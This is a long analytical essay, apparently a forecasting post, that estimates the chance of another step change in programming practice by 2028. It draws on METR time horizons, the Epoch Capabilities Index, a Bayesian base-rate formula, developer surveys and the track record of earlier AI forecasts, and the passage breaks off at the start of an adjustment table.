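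Noise affects the ECI too, though less severely. Suppose that ability rises by 2 points with each release, and each measured score has a typical random error of 1.3 points, which is about what GPT-5.2 Pro's interval implies. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of 1.8 points. This steady progress would look like a mix of breakthroughs and stagnation, because about one release in seven would appear to gain at least 4 points, twice the true figure, and another one in seven would appear to gain nothing.

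Using record scores adds a further distortion, because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its score. The next model then has to beat an inflated score, so it tends to show a small gain or miss the record. The actual gains since o1 have been steadier than in this example, and none exceeded 3.2 points. The errors of neighbouring models probably partly cancel, since the models often take the same tests. Even so, the difference between a gain of 1 point and a gain of 3 is too small to identify a jump.

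### Equal multiples are not equally hard

A time-horizon chart can also mislead when its measurements are accurate, because difficulty for AI barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found this by dropping METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They instead fitted one shared spline, a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and stay level in others, to the results of 26 models. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula.

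On the flat stretch, a small improvement in ability greatly lengthens the tasks a model can do, and so its horizon. The best models crossed that stretch between 2023 and early 2025. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every 82 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. These figures rest on only three models, whose horizon estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest that the flat stretch exaggerated the speed-up of 2024. The flat stretch also helps explain why METR found such a short doubling time when it used data from 2024 onward.

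The flat stretch cannot explain the whole speed-up, because Epoch AI also found a speed-up on the ECI, which does not use human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. Their correction matters most for comparisons between early models.

### How much of the trend survives

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of individual models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including uncertainty from failed attempts, tasks that only one or two people completed, and tasks whose length METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large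 as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend is more stable because doubling times depend on ratios. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the line on the chart moves up without changing its slope. At the latest doubling time, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. That is modest in a forecast of several years, but more than twice the usual gap between records.

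An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people would have finished sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they should and the newest models' horizons too low. Progress would then have been faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler's check also kept METR's choice of tasks, and the January revision had already shown that changing the tasks can move the doubling time by more than 10%.

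Agreement between benchmarks would be better evidence if the benchmarks were independent. METR has compared time horizons in several fields and found similar trends, but a critic writing in Transformer replied that the other benchmarks share the same faults: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The objection about training also applies to the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration, which mostly cover programming and mathematics.

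Patterns other than a steady doubling time also fit METR's results. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped curves to the data and found that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The records since o1 give little reason to expect the next release to be far above the trend, but they cannot show whether the trend will stay straight through 2027 and 2028.

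## Calculating a base rate for the next step change

Measured capability has risen so smoothly since late 2024 that no single score can signal the next change in programming practice. A forecaster can count past changes and assume that new ones will arrive at about the same rate. The table lists the candidate episodes from 2023 to 2025 and their results under two tests. The strict test requires about a third of professionals to change their default way of working within six months. The broad test requires only that skilled leading users gain a reliable new way of working.

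| Episode | Best date | Strict test | Broad test | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Fails | Doubtful | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in editors | Second half of 2024 | Fails | Partly passes | 0.5 |
| First command-line agents | May 2025 | Fails | Passes | 1 |
| Agents write most code | December 2025 | Narrowly passes | Passes | 1 |

The strict count is therefore one and the broad count is 2.5. The three failures under the strict count are consistent with the steady spread of AI tools in those years. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Neither annual rise reaches a third of the profession, although these figures would not show a change of default among developers who already used AI.

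The broad count is easier to dispute. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he didn't use Claude Code every day before Opus 4.5, because it needed correcting too often. If a leading user found the agents of May 2025 unreliable, perhaps they fail the broad test, and 2025 had one event instead of two. But Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted Claude Code in 2025 were still making far more commits months later. The broad count for the three years could range from one, if we exclude both the May 2025 agents and editors, to four, if we give every episode full credit.

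### From a count to a probability

If step changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance that t years pass without one is e^(−λt). For example, if changes come every two years on average, λ is 0.5 and the chance of a year without one is 61%.

Nobody knows λ, so the calculation averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record. It starts from a prior, which sets the weight of each rate before anyone looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, weights each rate by 1/√λ. After k events in T years, the weight on each rate is proportional to

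λ^(k − 0.5) × e^(−λT)

A long record with few events shifts the weight towards low rates, and a short record with many events shifts it towards high ones. Averaging e^(−λt) over these weights gives the chance of no event, and subtracting that from 1 gives

P(at least one event) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + 0.5)

With one event in three years, the chance of another in the next year is 1 − 0.75^1.5, or 35%. The table shows results for the three years to the end of 2025 and the four years to the end of 2026.

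| Events counted (k) | 3-year record: next year | 3-year record: next two years | 4-year record: next year | 4-year record: next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 23% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 35% | 54% | 28% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 72% | 43% | 64% |
| 3 | 63% | 83% | 54% | 76% |
| 4 | 73% | 90% | 63% | 84% |

The strict test counts one event from 2023 to 2025, so the one-event row applies. The broad count is 2.5, which means the true count is equally likely to be two or three. Averaging those two rows gives a 57% chance of another step change within one year and a 78% chance within two. The four-event row would require counting both GPT-4 and the editors as full events, which the evidence does not support.

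Many forecasters would use Laplace's rule of succession here, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule fails for events spread over time, because its estimate depends on how long a trial is. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one when a trial is a decade, but 52% when a trial is a year.

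Sevilla and Erdil's solution has the same form as the formula above but a different exponent. A prior that treats all units of time alike gives an exponent of k, and the Jeffreys prior gives k + ½. For a fixed period, Sevilla and Erdil recommend k + 1, which adds one imaginary event so that the formula also works when k is zero. After one event in four years, these exponents give a 20%, 28% and 36% chance of another in the next year. After three events in four years, they give 49%, 54% and 59%, so the choice of exponent matters less as events accumulate.

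### Adding 2026

No release in 2026 clearly passed the strict test, so the strict record is now one event in four years. The chance of another falls to 28% in 2027 and 46% by the end of 2028. Running many agents at once passed the broad test, but not clearly, and a cautious forecaster would count it as half an event at most. The broad count is now three, which puts the chance of another event at 54% in 2027 and 76% by the end of 2028.

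A programmer's account from November supports both verdicts. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes how the programmer spent too much time waiting for a single agent, but could sensibly run only about two or three in a terminal. The programmer then tried Grimm, a hedge fund's internal tool that runs between two and more than a hundred copies of Claude on one machine and lets them message each other. The post calls this as large a shift as AI coding itself, but adds that the AI companies have yet to make good products for it and that early adopters are still experimenting. The programmer consults for the fund, which has a large stake in Anthropic.

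The strict record for late 2026 is also incomplete, because surveys have not yet had time to detect a change that began in the autumn. Leaving out those months gives one event in 3.5 years and estimates of 31% and 49%. If surveys in spring 2027 show that a second strict change had begun by December 2026, the row for two events in four years will apply, and the estimates will rise to 43% and 64%.

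### Counting by release instead of by year

The formula can also estimate the chance that the next model will change programming, if T and t count releases instead of years. From March 2023 to mid-August 2026, 18 releases, including GPT-4, set a record on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general ability. One came in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in 2026. With one strict event in those 18 releases, the chance that the next record-setting release brings another is 8%.

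A rate per release can mislead when used to forecast a whole year. Seven record-setting releases in 2027 would give a 39% chance of a strict step change, and 14 would give 58%. But suppose ability kept rising by 14 points a year, as it has since September 2024. With 14 releases, each would gain one point instead of two, and developers would have equally good models by December either way. The estimate would rise by 19 percentage points only because companies had spread the same progress across more releases.

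Companies release models more often than they used to. Epoch AI lists three new Claude models for 2023 and seven for the first seven and a half months of 2026. A forecaster who estimated the rate of step changes per release from the early years and applied it to the recent pace of releases would predict far too many.

Measuring T and t in index points avoids this problem. The best score rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and one strict event in 36 points gives a 39% chance of another in the next 14 points. Calendar time gives 32% over the same period, because progress was slower early in the record. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the models most closely tied to the first agents and to the winter of 2025 respectively, did not set records on the index, so there is little reason to think that changes in practice follow the index more closely than the calendar.

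### Few events, counted with hindsight

One event is too little data to estimate a rate precisely. With one event in four years, the 90% interval for the rate runs from about one change every 23 years to about one a year. Those rates imply chances of 4% and 62% that a change happens in the next year. The 28% figure is an average over the rates in this interval and some outside it.

That one event is also borderline, because JetBrains placed only 31% of developers in its leading group, and some of them had surely switched before the winter. If it doesn't count, the strict count is zero and the estimates fall to 11% and 18%. This judgement about a few percentage points changes the forecast more than any choice of prior.

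The strict count looks more useful in hindsight than it would have been at the time, because the surveys needed to judge the winter episode came out between spring and late summer 2026. A forecaster applying the strict test on New Year's Eve 2025 would have counted no events in three years and given a 13% chance of one in 2026, even though a change that later passed the test was already under way.

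Leading users recognise changes sooner, but they may also name too many. On 4 January, Willison (2026) called the November models an inflection point, and the surveys later supported that view. By November 2026, Willison had counted three inflection points in twelve months, including the arrival of Fable-class models in June and July. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) named one for people who make computer games by describing them to an AI. Such a change can be real but affect few professionals. If every specialism can have its own inflection point, the count will grow as AI spreads into more of them, even if most programmers' work stays the same.

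The formula also treats the events as independent, but coding agents account for most of the broad count. Developers first got agents as products, then trusted them with most of the code, then ran several at once. If these are stages of one development, the four years contain only 1.5 broad events, counting the editors as half. The estimates then fall from 54% and 76% to 36% and 55%.

### Where the count starts, and whether the rate is constant

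*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that any rule of this kind needs a start date. The choice can change the answer a great deal. Counting from January 2022 adds two broad events, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Five events in five years give a 63% chance of another in the next year. If no AI tool changed programming between 2015 and 2021, starting in 2020 gives 52% and starting in 2015 gives 36%. Later start dates make more sense because models before Copilot could hardly have changed how programmers worked.

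Starting the record at a famous release causes a different error. A period chosen to begin with an event is certain to contain it, so Sevilla and Erdil leave that event out of the count. The record used here begins with GPT-4's release, which is another reason not to count that release. Starting from its exact date shortens the record to 3.8 years and raises the strict estimate for the next year from 28% to 30%.

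Willison's three inflection points show how large this error can be. Three events in one year would imply a 91% chance of another the following year. But Willison's twelve months begin with the November models, and excluding them lowers the figure to 82%. That is still too high to trust, because it comes from a single year chosen for being eventful.

The rate may not be constant. All four broad candidates since GPT-4, counting the one in 2026, came after the middle of 2024. If the rate had been constant since March 2023, four events would all come that late about 18% of the time, so chance could reasonably explain the timing. But the index has risen more than twice as fast since September 2024 as it did before, which makes it plausible that changes in practice have become more frequent.

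A forecaster who believes the rate is higher could use only the 2.5 years since mid-2024. The editors are then not counted, because they mark the start of the period, and 2.5 broad events remain. This gives estimates of 63% for one year and 82% for two, which are nine and six points higher than the estimates from the four-year period.

Detecting a doubling in the rate of step changes would take many years of data. But in simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the growth of model capability scores within two to three months. A forecaster can therefore learn quickly that models are improving faster, but has to guess how much faster software engineering practice will change as a result.

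### How much room is left

The next step change in practice cannot be another mass adoption of coding agents, because most professional developers already use them. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 68% of professional developers used coding agents every day at work in May to July 2026, and 90% used them at least weekly. Daily use can therefore rise by only 32 percentage points. JetBrains Research also found that more than half of developers wrote less than 20% of their code entirely by hand, and that one in five wrote no code without AI.

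The next change therefore has to concern how developers work with agents. Many had yet to make such a change in April 2026, when 69% of the agent users in Stack Overflow's survey worked with a single agent and 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. However, managing several agents makes most sense for people who already have agents write most of their code. If only they were likely to switch, the next change could not quite have reached a third of the profession in mid-2026, because JetBrains's leading group included just 31% of developers. As that group grows, more developers could make the next change and fewer are left to make the old one.

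Companies are also at very different stages of adopting AI. *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026) summarises industry reports in which agents at the most advanced companies open more pull requests than people do, while the median company pays $12 for an AI seat. These differences make it less likely that a third of all developers will shift within six months, because the advanced companies may finish changing before the others begin.

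The base rate does not cover some important changes. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who build with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. If agents took over that work, many engineers' jobs would change without changing how they produce code.

### Jumps in older technologies

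Because the AI record contains so few events, it makes sense to look at other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, then reaches 800 five years later. That rise would normally take 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

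AI Impacts found ten events that clearly broke from the earlier trend by more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About 32% of the trends it studied had at least one such jump, and the average rate was 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

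*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It classes 12 of them as having had a big jump, a subjective judgement based mostly on encyclopedia articles. Excluding printing, these technologies had their jump an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that has a jump at some point has about a 1% chance of it each year. For AI, the paper guesses a 30% chance of a large, clear jump at some point and, if there is one, a 2% chance of it each year.

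These rates are far below 28%, but they describe much larger events of a different kind. OpenAI's o1, the clearest capability jump since GPT-4, was a little over a year ahead of the older trend on the ECI. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not count o1. It also found no such jump in chess programs or from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that many people regard as a breakthrough. The survey is a reason to doubt that the next change in programming will come with an enormous leap in test scores, but it can't tell us how often programming practice changes.

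A commenter on the Wikipedia-based study similarly objected that a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly for years, but everyone else cares whether the effects reach them suddenly. Earlier changes in programming, such as the move from assembly language to compilers, would be a closer comparison, but AI Impacts did not study them.

The individual cases are more useful than the overall rate. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that early aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range, but could not beat the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When a plane managed it in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing rose about fourfold. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, when steady gains in reliability made delegation worthwhile. Grace adds that someone watching the trends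 could have predicted at least one such jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles.

Grace also found that jumps often came with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of those changes, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models followed the same pattern, with a jump and then faster progress. This is another reason not to assume that the rate of the early years still applies.

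### A question that surveys can settle

"Will AI transform programming again by 2028?" cannot produce a clear answer, because people will disagree about what happened. A better question names the practice, the size of the change and the data in advance:

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will at least a third of professional developers switch, within eight months, to running several coding agents at once or to merging agent-written code that nobody has fully read?*

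| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Several agents at once | On most working days, the developer has two or more agents working on different tasks at the same time |
| Unread code | The developer usually adds agents' code to shared projects without any person reading all of it |
| Size | The share of all professional developers who report one of these practices rises by at least 33 percentage points |
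| Speed | The rise occurs between two rounds of one survey that start no more than eight months apart, both within 2027 and 2028 |
| Main source | JetBrains's worldwide surveys, using weighted results |
| Backup source | Stack Overflow's surveys, or another survey with at least 1,000 professional developers in each round |
| Supporting evidence | Public repositories or a toolmaker's usage logs show the same practice growing over the same months |
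| Deadline | The organisation publishes both results by 31 March 2029 |
| Missing data | If no survey asks about either practice in two suitable rounds, the question is void |

Both rounds must come from the same survey, with the same wording and the same definition of a professional. Stack Overflow found that 37% of respondents used agents daily in April 2026, and JetBrains found 68% in May to July. Combining the two figures would give a rise of 31 points in about three months, but most of that probably comes from the surveys' different samples and questions. Even one organisation's figures can be hard to compare, as Our World in Data warns about Stack Overflow's 2026 survey.

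JetBrains already asks developers what percentage of their previous month's code was generated entirely by agents, and 22% answered more than 80%. A question about whether that share reaches 55% would be easier to settle because the wording, answer ranges and weights already exist, but it would mostly measure how far the change of December 2025 had spread. A rough starting point for the share of developers running several agents is 18%, because 59% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents in April and about 31% of those used more than one. If that share passes 67% before the first round, it can't rise another 33 points, so the question can no longer resolve to yes through that practice.

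The strict base rate of 46% for two years is too high for this question because it covers every kind of step change and makes no allowance for changes that go undetected. If we guess that 70% of changes would involve one of the two named practices, and that the surveys would detect 80% of those, the starting probability falls to about 26%.

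## How earlier forecasts fared, and reasons to adjust the base rate for 2027 and 2028

Forecasting from a base rate means assuming that the next two years will resemble the last four. Some forecasters expect the next two years to be quite different, mostly because they think AI will improve much faster. How much weight their forecasts deserve depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

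### Forecasts for 2025 were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then, over the course of 2027, becomes far more capable than people. Its checkable figures included a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. That month, a reader noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the record was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which was roughly half the forecast gain. The target was also just above 84%, the likely ceiling for a model that had not memorised any answers.

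Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the rest of the scenario's figures for 2025. They found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 75%, a gain predicted to take 12 months takes 16. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By the summer of 2025, models had not reached the eight-hour time horizons that Greenblatt had thought possible by then.

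A prediction about how developers would use AI missed by more. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) tracks a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Developers whom JetBrains surveyed in the summer of 2026 said agents wrote only 47% of their code. The prediction was closer for Anthropic itself, where Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code by May 2026.

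### Forecasts for 2026 were too slow

In late 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen of its staff answered an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Those answers imply a median forecast of about 22 hours, which one commenter thought was far above the trend.

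Ajeya Cotra published a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. Her median was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The median implied that horizons would double about every six months after Claude Opus 4.5. Five weeks after the forecast, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The February estimate of 12 hours was consistent with the forecast of 24 hours for December, but the forecast allowed for only one doubling in the remaining ten months. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's test set that METR thought would take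 people more than eight hours.

METR's growth rates allow a rough check of both forecasts. The table takes two estimates for Opus 4.6, one based on all of METR's tasks and one excluding the public tasks, and extends each to 31 December 2026 at those rates.

| Opus 4.6's horizon in February | Doubling every 131 days (METR, January) | Doubling every 3.6 months (METR, November) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 68 hours | 95 hours |
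| 7.2 hours | 41 hours | 57 hours |

All four results exceed the 32 hours that METR's staff thought unlikely and the 40 hours that Cotra gave a one-in-five chance. Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours looks much closer, though a little high. The results are extrapolations, and the level of the time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human timings could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Dividing the lowest result by 2.3 gives 18 hours, which is still above the 16-hour threshold but below the 32-hour one.

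### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

In late 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts for the arrival of an Automated Coder, after AI had progressed more slowly than in its scenario. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo's median arrival date was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The timing was unlucky, because in the same month programmers such as Karpathy were handing most of their coding to agents.

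Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. One reason was that horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. At four months per doubling, this lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, but it is based on his judgement rather than a measurement.

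By August the group preferred a method that did not require guessing this horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time left = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. The ratio is 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 20% faster, the top of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's trial, the same formula would give May 2029. So a large disagreement about present uplift moves the date by only a year, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by nearly two years.

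The group shortened its forecasts much more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. Either the model behind that forecast was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The group's first search for faults in the model was inconclusive.

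### What kind of errors these were

Forecasters expected too much of 2025 and, in forecasts made around New Year, too little of 2026, plausibly because they gave too much weight to the latest few months. These misses are not independent, because METR's staff, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all relied heavily on METR's time horizons.

Sceptics have done no better. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's chart to justify short timelines, but a 2026 addition to the post reads, "It looks like I was wrong!"

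Most of these forecasts got the direction right but the speed wrong, which is a reason to distrust precise dates but not to change the base rate. Nearly all of them concern what models can do. The exception is Amodei's prediction, which failed mainly because the profession adopted agents more slowly than Anthropic did. One case is weak evidence, but it is relevant because the strict test depends on adoption across the profession.

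### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to go above the base rate is that AI now helps to build better AI. Cotra argues that if this has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers far more. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

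Researchers need both labour and computing power to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then settles on about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because both come from one company and people judge their own speed poorly.

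If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less convinced that progress will then keep accelerating. If extra labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought, though it could still become a tight limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them. Mowshowitz reports that METR had observed no such bottleneck by October.

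Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to estimate when AI will be able to replace the best researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The best score across all companies did not start rising faster both times. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. If so, its progress may continue at the new rate without accelerating further. METR's view that AI accounts for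 most of the current acceleration counts against this explanation, but much of METR's evidence is secret.

OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions or work as an agent. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on company code that the models had not seen in training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

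*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that much of the fall came from a backlog of delayed progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research arriving at once. Two years of progress at the old rate would explain less than half of the fall. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate was lower than it would otherwise have been, and gw thinks OpenAI also caught up on unused computing power. If gw is right, the fall should slow in 2027. A backlog will no longer be a good explanation if the fall continues at the same rate for another year.

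If the pace of change in programming doubled, the next two years would count as four in the base-rate formula, and the chance of a strict step change by the end of 2028 would rise from 46% to 65%. A full doubling would be too large an adjustment, because the acceleration is much clearer at Anthropic than in the field as a whole, and programming practice follows model ability only loosely. Counting the two years as two and a half raises the chance from 46% to 52%.

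### New models and new habits already in use

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures include one such model, which Cotra and Denain left out when they calculated the trend. These unreleased models make some further improvement in 2027 more certain, because it no longer depends on research that may fail. But companies also had unreleased models throughout the past four years, so the base rate already accounts for most of this effect.

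More frequent releases add almost nothing, because companies may just be dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

Working habits at the AI companies are a better reason to raise the base rate slightly. When leading users handed over most of their coding in December 2025, about a third of the profession followed by the middle of 2026. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers began running many agents at once, so there is already a candidate for the next strict change. But this was expensive, and others do not always follow within six months, as the first agents of 2025 showed.

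### Naam's objection

Naam argues that the charts behind the most aggressive forecasts are wrong about real work, and supports this by comparing two estimates of the 80% time horizon. One converts a model's ECI score to METR's scale. The other uses data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff's agents perform. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

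A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If the gap stayed constant, agents doing real work would take until mid-2028 to reach the level METR's trend predicts for the start of 2027. But Naam says the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If so, the forecasts are wrong about the rate as well as the level, and the delay gets longer every year. Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks, which requires tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed and so excludes the messiest work.

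The main reply is that the two estimates measure different things. METR's tasks are tidy, while a company's own work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, and found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee is about two minutes. So although the gap of 33 to 41 times between tidy tasks and office work is large, it is not surprising.

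This reply explains the gap but not its growth, which partly depends on the success rate Naam chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's results for March and October gives a 50% horizon that grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, from 13 minutes to 17. Both 80% figures are shaky because they come from tasks that take people two to eight hours. Researchers also give better agents harder tasks, which hides some improvement. Even so, progress looks slower on real work than on METR's tasks. METR says it mostly builds tasks it expects models to master within a year or two, which could make progress on them unusually fast.

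Epoch AI's own trial supports Naam's claim about the level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's daily work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam's objection is strongest against forecasts that AI will replace researchers in 2027. It applies less to the next change in programming, because developers handed most of their coding to agents while the agents were still unreliable at long, messy tasks. The objection is mainly a reason to raise the base rate only slightly to account for faster AI research.

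### Reasons for fewer changes

Part of the rapid progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, and companies can't keep expanding it at the same rate. When it uses 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total, but when it uses half, the same increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. One forecast from early 2026 had this limit slowing progress from 2026, with time horizons again doubling every seven months by the end of 2027. No slowdown is visible yet in METR's figures from November. Models would still improve every year during a slowdown, so this is a reason to lower the base rate by only a few percentage points.

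Companies may also choose to slow down. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before most programmers could use a model of its class, and later temporarily suspended access to Fable 5. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their November forecast, although they urge the industry to adopt one. Their dates are therefore estimates of what is technically possible. If delays removed six months from the next two years, the strict chance would fall from 46% to 38%. A 50% chance of such delays lowers it by four points. The effect on practice could be smaller, because developers have not yet used everything existing models can do.

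Checking the work is a harder limit. AI Forecast Ledger quotes an Ars Technica report of a study in which human review "absorbed" the gains from coding agents, so developers produced more code but no more finished software. The delegation formula shows why better models may not help much. For a one-hour task with 40 minutes of briefing and review, raising the success rate from 81% to 95% saves about 8 minutes, while halving the briefing and review time saves 20 minutes.

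Developers could avoid this limit if they stopped reading all the code, which would be a step change. They would need much more reliable agents, and nobody can yet say how close those are. METR does not publish horizons at 99% success because that would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Judgement is also hard to train because a computer cannot easily score it, but it is improving. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

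The last reason to lower the base rate is that developers have little manual coding left to hand over, so the next change that meets the strict test would have to come mainly from those who already rely on agents. That group will probably grow in 2027, but developers may join it and adopt the newer habits too gradually for a third of the profession to switch within any six-month period. This matters much less for the broad test, which requires only leading users to change how they work.

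### The size of each adjustment

The table gives adjustments, in percentage points, to the chance of at least one step change by the end of 2028. The starting points are 46% for the strict test and 76% for the broad one. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, and a reasonable forecaster could halve or double any of them.

| Reason | Direction | Strict test (judgement) | Broad test (judgement) |
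|---|---|---|---|
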